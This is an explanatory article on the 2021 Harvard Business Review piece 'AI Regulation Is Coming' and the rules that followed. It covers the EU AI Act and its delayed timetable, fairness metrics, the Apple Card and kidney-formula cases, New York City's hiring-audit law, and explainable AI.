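# "AI Regulation Is Coming": the 2021 Harvard Business Review article by François Candelon and co-authors, and the rules that followed

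## The article, its authors and the EU law it expected

In 2021 the *Harvard Business Review* published "AI Regulation Is Coming", which advised company executives to prepare for coming laws on artificial intelligence. Three of its four authors worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. François Candelon was a managing director and senior partner there and ran its think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute. Rodolphe Charme di Carlo was a partner in the Paris office, and Midas De Bondt was a project leader in Brussels. The fourth author, Theodoros Evgeniou, was a professor of decision sciences and technology management at the business school INSEAD.

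Two companion articles make the same case to a wider business readership. Candelon and Evgeniou (2021) published *With A.I., business leaders must prioritize safety over speed* in *Fortune* on 3 September, and Candelon, Charme di Carlo and colleagues published *What companies can do to prepare for AI regulations* in *The Edge Singapore* soon after. The law they mainly anticipated was then a European Union draft, which the EU adopted in 2024 as the AI Act, its general law on AI. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's most demanding rules until December 2027 and August 2028.

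BCG sells help with the kind of preparation its partners recommended. *Responsible AI Belongs on the CEO Agenda*, also from BCG, presents the firm's own "responsible AI" framework as help for companies responding to whatever regulation comes. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the advice to create new roles, audits and monitoring processes, because a consultancy earns money when clients decide they need them. It has little bearing on the forecast that regulation was coming, since anyone could read the EU's draft.

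### The argument of 2021

The *Edge Singapore* article opens with privacy. Ireland's data protection authority had just fined WhatsApp €225 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and China had passed its first data protection law. Candelon and colleagues called such laws probably only the tip of the iceberg. They argued that attention was moving from the data itself to what software does with it, especially algorithms that diagnose cancer, drive a car, approve a loan or grade an exam.

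They gave companies two reasons to act early: to avoid trouble with regulators and to keep the trust of customers and other stakeholders. On trust, Candelon and Evgeniou cited an Economist Intelligence Unit study in which as many as 60% of executives reported that their organisations had turned down AI suppliers the previous year over concerns about responsibility. That figure covers business customers and doesn't show how consumers behave. They also suggested that a company that balanced the rewards and risks of AI well might gain a lasting advantage over competitors. In the column, they treated regulation as a question of strategy as much as compliance. They said executives should ask how far to adapt a product to each country's AI rules, whether every market would still be worth serving, and whether a central unit should connect AI operations that local rules had separated.

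The *Edge Singapore* piece closes by warning that companies that fail to engage early may lose public trust and trigger "unnecessarily restrictive regulations", which would reduce their profits and the good that AI could do for consumers and society. The authors gave no example of this happening. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and legislators cited the widespread use of such systems as a reason. The ban is only a partial example, because misuse led to a new rule but that rule would be hard to call unnecessary.

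The companion article is organised around three risks. The first is unfair outcomes. An algorithm trained on biased data will pick up that bias and may amplify it, and a single flaw can affect millions of people. The second is a lack of transparency, since people need to understand a bad decision before they can correct it, and the most powerful algorithms are often the hardest to understand. The third comes from systems that keep learning while in use, so the same input can produce different results at different times.

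All three problems involve accountability. Regulators have mostly applied ordinary anti-discrimination law when an algorithm discriminates, but it is harder to establish who is responsible for the decision. Candelon and Evgeniou held that an accountable company must be able to explain why its algorithms decide as they do. Algorithms that keep changing also need monitoring, so they wanted "sentinel" processes and a wider remit for chief risk officers. The problems also make each other worse. A bank cannot properly answer for refusing a loan if it cannot explain the refusal, and an explanation of last month's model may not apply to the model that refused the loan today.

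Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, highlighted two other points in a short write-up of the *Harvard Business Review* article: AI can help measure bias in human decisions as well as cause bias itself, and companies that explain their systems well will find it easier to win over consumers and regulators.

Candelon extended the argument in two later articles. In *Why AI Needs a Social License*, Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022) argued that, beyond obeying the law, companies must win society's acceptance for each use of AI, much as mining companies need the goodwill of the communities around a mine. A year later, in *Why AI Regulation Is an Opportunity for CEOs*, Rulf, Candelon and colleagues advised chief executives to build one internal framework for all the digital laws they face, add regional branches where those laws conflict, join government test programmes and share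 their expertise with regulators.

### What was already on the table

The EU had taken steps toward regulating AI before the article appeared. The GDPR, in force since May 2018, already touched on automated decisions. In 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a white paper on AI subtitled "A European approach to excellence and trust". "Excellence" meant promoting the technology and "trust" meant dealing with its dangers. In April 2021 the Commission presented a revised plan for developing AI and a draft law, which it said together served both aims. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* traces the draft law to the white paper's second aim, addressing the risks of AI in certain contexts.

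The Commission published that draft on 21 April 2021, more than four months before the *Fortune* column. It already planned to prohibit certain harmful practices, impose mandatory requirements on high-risk systems, and require much less of the rest, as the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021) reported that May. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal lists among its aims a single market for lawful and safe AI, without the fragmentation that separate national laws would bring. That aim matters to the companies Candelon and Evgeniou were addressing. The two worried about rules that differ from country to country, and an EU-wide regulation reduces those differences within Europe but not between Europe and the rest of the world.

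China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also issued draft rules for algorithmic systems in August 2021, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in Global Government Forum's *AI regulation is coming. Here’s how governments can get it right* (2021). Candelon and colleagues pointed to new legal responsibilities for companies that run algorithms in web search, e-commerce and short video. By the time the companion articles appeared, some regulation was close to certain, but its timing and exact duties were much harder to foresee.

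### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The Commission describes four levels of risk.

The highest risk level covers uses that the EU considers unacceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

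High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. A listed system can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider has to document that judgement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by product safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Of the four examples in the 2021 article, loans and exam grades are on the list, and software that diagnoses cancer will usually be high-risk as a medical device. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, to which the EU intends to add matching requirements later.

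Below these two levels, some systems are subject only to transparency rules. Article 50 covers chatbots, which pose a risk of impersonation or deception, and requires the makers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output as artificial. The Act leaves all other systems, which make up most AI, largely unregulated.

Duties also depend on a company's role. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If a software firm sells a recruitment tool to a retailer, the software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. A bank that builds a credit model and uses it under its own name is both. Providers have most of the technical duties. They must run risk and quality management systems, look for bias, keep documentation and monitor the system after sale. In the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of a later amendment, the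 EU's legislators named the dangers these requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. All three of the article's risks have a recognisable counterpart in that list, although unpredictable behaviour is broader than continued learning.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many products an outside body can be involved, but among the listed uses only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, currently involve outside assessors. Providers of credit-scoring or recruitment systems do the assessment themselves. In 2023, Rulf and colleagues expected a stricter rule. They wrote that a bank with an AI assistant for its financial advisers would probably have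 a high-risk system and would need a certificate from the EU before launch. Under the Act as it stands, such a bank would carry out the assessment itself.

The draft law that the four authors could read had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary that shares its title with the law, links the addition to the rapid spread of generative AI.

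Rules based on a system's purpose are hard to apply to a model that has no single purpose, so the chapter attaches duties to the model itself. Providers must keep technical documentation and pass information to the companies that build on their models, as EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains in its guide to the Act's annexes. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission supervises these models directly through its AI Office. A retailer or an insurer may deploy a high-risk system that its provider built on another company's model, in which case the Act regulates both the system and the underlying model.

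### The timetable and why it slipped

The EU planned from the start to phase the Act in. The high-risk rules were to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both, which led to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Published accounts differ on when the EU adopted the regulation, but its text establishes the sequence. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the regulation on 29 June, and both institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July. The 29 May date on the Parliament research service's timeline matches none of these steps. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

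| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules outside the high-risk chapter |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking duties for content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
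| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come with an exemption. A company that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether they change or not.

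Missing technical standards were a major cause of the delay. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into specifications that engineers can follow. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, it has to show compliance some other way, and the authorities may not agree.

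The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records delays in writing the standards for high-risk AI systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

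Standards are only part of the explanation. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli pointed out that they are voluntary and that the Act could legally apply without them. But the Act could not work without national authorities to enforce it, and many member states had not finished setting theirs up. Caroli therefore considered the governments' lateness the more important factor. The legislators named both causes in the Digital Omnibus without ranking them.

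In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU mostly delayed the AI Act's difficulties, which she believes lie in its design. She argues that the standards are meant to serve such different fields that one that works in healthcare may be close to useless in policing. Few outside assessors, she says, are qualified to apply the Act and the product laws together, and only a handful of leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk. She warns that a provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. Her one clear exception is the ban on non-consensual sexual images, which she calls a good rule.

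For the companies the 2021 article addressed, her description is largely right. The Omnibus did not change the list of high-risk uses, so a bank that scores credit or an employer that screens applicants faces much the same obligations, sixteen months later than first planned. The Omnibus made larger changes elsewhere. It moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope and into the separate law on machinery safety, and it gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, chiefly where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

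AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group based in Berlin, argues in *The AI Omnibus* that the Commission should have supplied guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening a settled law before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. The group wants the original protections kept, whereas Raposo wants rules that companies can follow, but both fault the EU for not doing the preparatory work.

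The dates may also change. The EU has already moved the deadline that now falls in December 2027 once, and the Commission plans a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of its digital laws for the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*.

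## Unfair decisions and how the law tests for them

Candelon and colleagues traced most unfair outcomes to biased training data. Their examples include online advertising, where algorithms choose an audience by age, race, religion or gender, and hospital software, where a mistake can do much more harm.

An algorithm's scale lets one flaw affect millions of people and can also make that flaw harder to notice. Candelon and Evgeniou pointed out that an algorithm may be fair on average but unfair in one region, because people there behave differently from the average customer and the training data may not reflect them. Suppose that in a lender's national data, people who change address frequently miss more payments. In a town that depends on seasonal work, moving often may have little to do with whether someone repays a loan. The model would then reject good borrowers there, even though its national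 figures looked fine.

### The advice to managers

Candelon and colleagues wanted managers to understand the stakes before deciding, starting with the impact of the outcome. When a decision seriously affects someone's life, a company may do better to avoid AI or add human judgement. But they also told companies to compare the algorithm's fairness with that of the people who would otherwise decide.

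The history of American lending shows why that comparison matters. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) recounts that before the 1970s, credit managers relied on their "judgment" or "intuition", and women typically needed a male co-signer. Lenders adopted statistical scoring partly to reduce that kind of bias, but they kept using data tied to discriminatory assumptions until the law stopped them.

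The article's next factor was the kind of decision. People tend to trust software with tasks that seem mechanical, such as optimising a timetable, and to prefer human judgement for decisions that seem subjective. This tendency helps predict how customers will react, but it is a poor guide to where bias lies, because a calculation can look mechanical and still treat people differently by race, as the one in the article's kidney example did.

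The article's third factor, the limits to scale, follows from regional unfairness. If an algorithm is unfair in some markets, the company has to adjust it for them, which costs money.

### The kidney formula

Candelon and colleagues wrote that prominent hospitals used software to prioritise patients for kidney transplants, and that a study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* had found that the software discriminated against Black patients. They blamed most such cases on biased training data. The study that fits their description, by Ahmed and colleagues, examined a formula with an explicit adjustment for race, not a trained model.

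The formula estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and a higher figure means healthier kidneys. If the patient was Black, doctors multiplied the result by 1.159. In the US, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the figure falls below 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify. The multiplier would raise the estimate to 20.9 for an otherwise identical Black patient, who would not qualify until the disease got worse.

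Ahmed's team reviewed the records of more than 56,000 patients in one Massachusetts health system, 2,225 of whom identified as African American, and recalculated their results without the multiplier. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Study Reveals the Influence of Race Correction in Kidney Disease Care* (2020) reports that 743 of the 2,225, or 33%, would have moved to a more severe stage of the disease. It also reports that 64 patients would have met the criteria for referral to a transplant assessment, but doctors had not referred, assessed or wait-listed any of them. The researchers cautioned that they had studied a single health system with relatively few Black patients.

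The multiplier was based on studies from one or two decades earlier, which had found different kidney values in Black patients without a clear biological explanation. People had put it in the formula as a visible number, so they could take it out. In June 2022 the national transplant network required hospitals to use race-neutral estimates for every new registration on the waiting list. A company that finds a similar bias in a trained model usually can't remove it by deleting a single number.

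The case does support the article's point about scale, because hospitals across the country used the same kind of formula. In 2023 the network told them to give back the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) describes a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then declined slowly, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The study compared trends before and after the policy, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the policy is the likely cause because other candidates saw no similar jump.

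### The Apple Card

The *Fortune* column begins with a Danish man who reported in November 2019 that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although both had applied with the same financial information. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap. Candelon and Evgeniou attributed the problem to glitches in Apple's algorithms and thought it might have affected tens of thousands of women. By their account, New York's financial regulator cleared Apple only after the company quietly raised wives' limits to match their husbands'.

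Six months before the column, however, the New York State Department of Financial Services had reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. The department obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. It used regression analysis, which can compare applicants while holding other characteristics equal.

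The Department looked for both disparate treatment, which means using sex or another protected characteristic on purpose, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral-looking policy that produces unequal results for a protected group. It found no evidence of a violation of either kind. When asked about the individual complaints, the bank gave lawful reasons for each decision. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

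Goldman Sachs raised the credit limits of the two women in the best-known complaints within days. Two increases could hardly have altered the result for 400,000 applicants, so the column's suggestion that they helped clear Apple is implausible. The Department did fault the companies for poor customer service and for telling customers too little about how the bank set their terms.

Even so, the finding is narrower than "cleared" suggests. The Department compared women with men who had equivalent credit characteristics, so it treated differences in those characteristics as a legitimate reason for different terms. It acknowledges in its report that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination. A lender can therefore pass this test even if its terms reflect past discrimination. The report also omits the detailed regression results, so outsiders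 cannot check how closely the men and women matched.

### Conditional demographic disparity

The main difficulty with "conditional demographic disparity", the one fairness metric that Candelon and colleagues mention, is again deciding which differences between people to hold equal. They noted that Amazon was experimenting with the metric and that there was no agreed definition of fairness. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) had proposed it as a standard form of evidence for European discrimination cases, building on earlier work by computer scientists.

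The calculation starts with plain demographic disparity. For a given group, it is the group's share of all refusals minus its share of all approvals. A positive result means that the group makes up more of the refusals than of the approvals. The conditional version repeats this within subgroups, such as applicants for the same job or the same loan, and averages the results, weighting each subgroup by its size. In AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, the formula amounts to this:

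CDD = (n₁ × DD₁ + n₂ × DD₂ + …) / n

Here DD₁ is the disparity in the first subgroup, n₁ is the number of people in it, and n is the total number of people.

A hypothetical bank offers two loans, each with 100 applicants. It refuses 80% of applicants for loan 1 and 20% for loan 2, regardless of their group. Group D accounts for 80 of the applicants for loan 1 but only 20 of those for loan 2.

| | D refused | D approved | Others refused | Others approved | Disparity for D |
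|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan 1 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
| Loan 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| Both loans | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 | 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 |

Across the bank, group D has 68% of the refusals and 32% of the approvals, a disparity of 0.36. Within each type of loan the disparity is zero, so the conditional disparity is also zero.

An American employment lawyer might use another test. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies published in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The bank approves 32% of group D and 68% of the others, a ratio of 47%. If these were hiring decisions, they would fall far below the 80% threshold, although they pass the other test. We can't determine by calculation which test is right.

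The best-known real example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap largely disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. In the published figures for six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 0.14. The conditional formula gives −0.02 for the same figures, a very slight disparity in women's favour.

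Women did slightly worse than men in two of the six departments and better in the other four, and these differences cancel out in that average. Wachter and colleagues' original definition is stricter because it counts a disparity in any subgroup. They recognised that searching every possible subgroup would turn up some disparities by chance.

Deciding which subgroups are legitimate is harder. Comparing customers within each type of loan makes sense if they choose freely between loans, but it would be badly misleading if the bank had steered group D towards the loan that is hard to get. According to the New York report, Wells Fargo settled with the US government in 2012 after investigators found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers to subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. An analyst who compared customers only within each type of mortgage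 could miss that discrimination.

For this reason Wachter and colleagues intended the metric as an early warning for companies and as evidence for judges, who would still decide whether a disparity had a good explanation. Amazon has since closed Clarify, its tool for calculating such metrics, to new customers. AWS's *Clarify availability change* dates the closure to 30 July 2026 and says customers can compute the bias metrics with their own code.

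### European law has no pass mark

European discrimination law also sets no numerical limit on disparities between groups. It allows a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Wachter and colleagues reviewed European Court of Justice and national court decisions and found that judges used statistics rarely and inconsistently, with no standard threshold for an illegal disparity.

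Some courts had asked whether the protected group made up most of the people who lost out. This test works well enough for women, who are about half the population, but it fails small minorities. In the authors' example, a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision against all 10 Black employees. Under the majority test, the company could avoid an initial finding of discrimination by deciding against 10 white employees as well. Comparing the group's share of those who lost out with its share of those who did not would reveal the disparity.

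Once a claimant has made a convincing initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which has to disprove the link with the protected characteristic or justify the rule. If the company refuses to supply relevant information, a court may hold that against it. This matters with algorithms because usually only the company has the data needed to calculate a disparity.

The AI Act adds duties that providers must meet before anyone complains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows their current wording. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant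 and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical setting where customers will use the system, to the extent its purpose requires. This last duty addresses Candelon and Evgeniou's worry about a model that is fair on average but unfair in one place.

Article 10 sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the provider defines them. The invented bank could choose conditional demographic disparity in advance, set a strict limit and pass with a score of zero. It would have failed if it had chosen the ratio of approval rates and a limit of four-fifths. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) warns of this "fairness hacking", in which a company picks the metric that makes its algorithm look fair. Fixing the metric beforehand stops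 a company from choosing one after it has seen the results, but a company that knows its data can often guess which metric will suit it.

Meding's main criticism is that Article 10 covers the data that go into a system but mostly not the decisions that come out. The Act does not define "bias", and unfairness can also come from an algorithm's design. The criticism is fair for Article 10, but other parts of the Act do address discrimination. Article 9 requires providers to deal with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination, and the technical documentation must cover potentially discriminatory impacts. Older discrimination laws also apply to the decisions. The kidney formula would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the formula is a fixed equation that doctors apply.

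To calculate these disparities, a company has to know who belongs to which group. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, so a bank may be unable to check whether it treats ethnic minorities fairly. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited exception. In 2026 the European Union moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that bias can also arise from how a system is used, and in tools that the Act does not class as high-risk.

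A company may still use the sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary, and it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit and record access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. For the companies and systems that the 2026 extension added, Article 4a permits the search for bias but does not require it.

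Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. Meding notes that the methods for these assessments still have significant gaps. What all these duties require in practice will depend heavily on the unfinished technical standards.

### New York City makes employers publish a number

New York City has a much narrower rule, which does require a specific calculation. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to apply in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an independent auditor must calculate an "impact ratio" for each race and gender category. This is the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the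 most frequently selected category, the same calculation that gave 0.47 for the invented bank.

The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that use such tools on people living in the city, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Employers have to notify candidates or employees and post a summary of the audit on their websites, so job applicants can see a figure for the tool's actual results. The AI Act's technical documentation, by contrast, is mainly for regulators and outside assessors.

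*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the interpretation of the audit evidence to the auditor or a standards body. They also do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If a tool ranks men and women equally but the interviews that follow favour men, an audit of the tool alone would miss the bias. The audits also cover only race or ethnicity and sex or gender, so an employer could publish good ratios while its tool screened out older or disabled applicants.

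Compliance looks weak. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites 2024 research by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. This count is not enough to calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers use tools that the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. If an employer decides it does not, it has no audit to publish, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that is breaking the law. Penalties for violations start at $500.

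## Explaining an algorithm's decisions

A rejected job applicant can't learn from a published bias audit why a hiring tool turned them down, because the audit compares groups. Candelon and colleagues thought some unfair or unsafe decisions were unavoidable, and asked how much explanation people could reasonably expect.

### Global and local explanations

The companion article sorts explanations into two groups. A global explanation covers every outcome of a process and sets out the rules or formulas that connect the inputs. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as a refused loan.

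Suppose a lender to small businesses scores each applicant with the formula below, counting money in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 100.

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in business

The formula is the global explanation. Anyone who has it can work out the result for any applicant and see which factors the lender ignores. An applicant with an income of 60, debts of 15 and two years in business scores 120 − 45 + 10 = 85, so the lender refuses the loan.

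The applicant is 15 points short and would have been approved with an income 7.5 higher or with debts 5 lower. Each of these changes gives a local explanation of the decision. Researchers call this type of explanation "counterfactual" because it describes a change that would have altered the decision.

A counterfactual is short and gives the applicant something to act on, but it leaves a lot out. Three more years in business would also have been enough, as would an income higher by 3 combined with debts lower by 3, and the lender chooses which of these to mention. "Debts lower by 5" also doesn't show how the lender treats anyone else, so finding discrimination still requires figures on many applicants.

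### MYbank and the price of explanation

"AI Regulation Is Coming" uses MYbank, part of Alibaba's Ant Group, as its example of a system too complex to explain. MYbank approved small-business loans in under three minutes without human involvement, using more than 3,000 inputs from across Alibaba's businesses. Candelon and colleagues thought it practically impossible to explain clearly how MYbank reached a specific assessment, let alone give a global explanation.

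An algorithm's decisions are hard to explain partly because it uses so many inputs, and partly because those inputs can interact. A patient reader could check a formula with 3,000 separate terms one by one. In more powerful models, however, the effect of one input depends on others. For example, debt might count heavily against a shop with falling sales but hardly at all against one with rising sales. Three thousand inputs form about 4.5 million pairs, and many more combinations of three or more.

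A local explanation, which covers a single decision, is more feasible than "AI Regulation Is Coming" suggested. A bank can change an applicant's data, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, without knowing how the model works internally. It is harder to find a useful counterfactual, meaning a change to the data that would have led to a different decision. A higher income with unchanged sales may not describe any real business, and a list of tiny changes to forty obscure inputs would be true but useless.

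Candelon and Evgeniou worried most about accuracy. They wrote that algorithms that are easier to explain are usually less accurate than "black box" ones, whose workings people cannot follow. A company that used only the explainable kind would get worse results. Because countries would demand different degrees of explanation, Ant might be unable to use its credit system outside China.

Candelon and colleagues also listed insurance underwriting, self-driving cars and tailored payment terms between businesses as areas where strict duties might hold companies back. They concluded that explanation comes at "a stiff price" and may not always be worthwhile. A company that chose not to provide it would have to accept some unfair outcomes in return for better overall accuracy, or stop using AI.

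Candelon and his co-authors also wrote that if Citibank could build explainable AI for small-business credit that was as powerful as Ant's, it would "certainly dominate" the EU and US markets. That is overconfident, because lenders also compete on interest rates, and much of Ant's strength comes from Alibaba data that Citibank does not have.

### How much accuracy explanation costs

Neither companion article gives figures for the loss of accuracy, and some researchers doubt that such a loss is typical. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a "myth" that the trade-off is necessary in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes, debts and payment records. She argued that complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data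 once it is properly prepared.

Rudin drew on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The team's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

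Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but she reported that three rules based on age and past crimes were just as accurate. The long form also makes errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one.

Rudin pointed out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple public rule instead. Part of the "stiff price" may therefore be the seller's lost revenue, which is a weaker reason than lost accuracy to excuse companies from explaining their algorithms' decisions.

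More recent research supports much of Rudin's case but suggests that some trade-off between accuracy and interpretability remains. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network for tabular data. On two datasets it matched all the opaque models in the main comparison, including XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees. On a third it fell slightly behind XGBoost, and on a fourth it only equalled logistic regression, a much older and simpler technique. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a handful of datasets.

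The type of data seems to matter most. Generalised additive models fit a separate curve to each input and add up the results, much as the invented lender adds up three terms. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but perform less well where complex interactions between inputs dominate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, finds that models designed to use as few elements as possible take significantly longer to train.

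The claim that interpretable models are "usually less accurate" is therefore too strong for ordinary loan files. It may still be true of MYbank, if the value of its 3,000 inputs lies in how they combine. Ant could find out by training an interpretable model on the same data and comparing how many borrowers default under each model.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many companies keep the opaque model and add a tool that explains its outputs afterwards. One popular tool, SHAP, takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the invented lender's average applicant has an income of 70, debts of 10 and four years in business, and so scores 130. The refused applicant scores 45 points lower, and SHAP would attribute 20 of those points to income, 15 to debt and 10 to the shorter time in business.

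This division is exact for a simple formula, but an explanation of a complicated model can differ from what the model does. Rudin argued that a separate explanation can never match an opaque model completely, because if it did, the company could use the explanation instead. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten.

A simple model built to explain an algorithm can predict the right result for the wrong reason. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race. Rudin replied that the scores might depend on race only because race correlates with age and criminal history.

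*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats the warning that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, may be unfaithful to a model's actual reasoning. It cites Rudin and another older paper, so it shows that the concern persists but adds no new measurement. Rudin's argument shows that an approximation must be wrong somewhere, but how often depends on the model and the tool. If a bank checks a counterfactual by running the real model again, it avoids this problem because no second model is involved.

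### Whether the GDPR already gave a right to an explanation

Candelon and colleagues wrote that the GDPR "already describes" a right to obtain an explanation of an algorithm's decision. The words they quoted come from recital 71. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

The binding articles are less direct. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions by contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers disagreed about whether that amounted to a right to an explanation, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to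 explanation* (2024) recounts. The sentence in "AI Regulation Is Coming" was accurate about the text in 2021, but it made the law sound more settled than it was.

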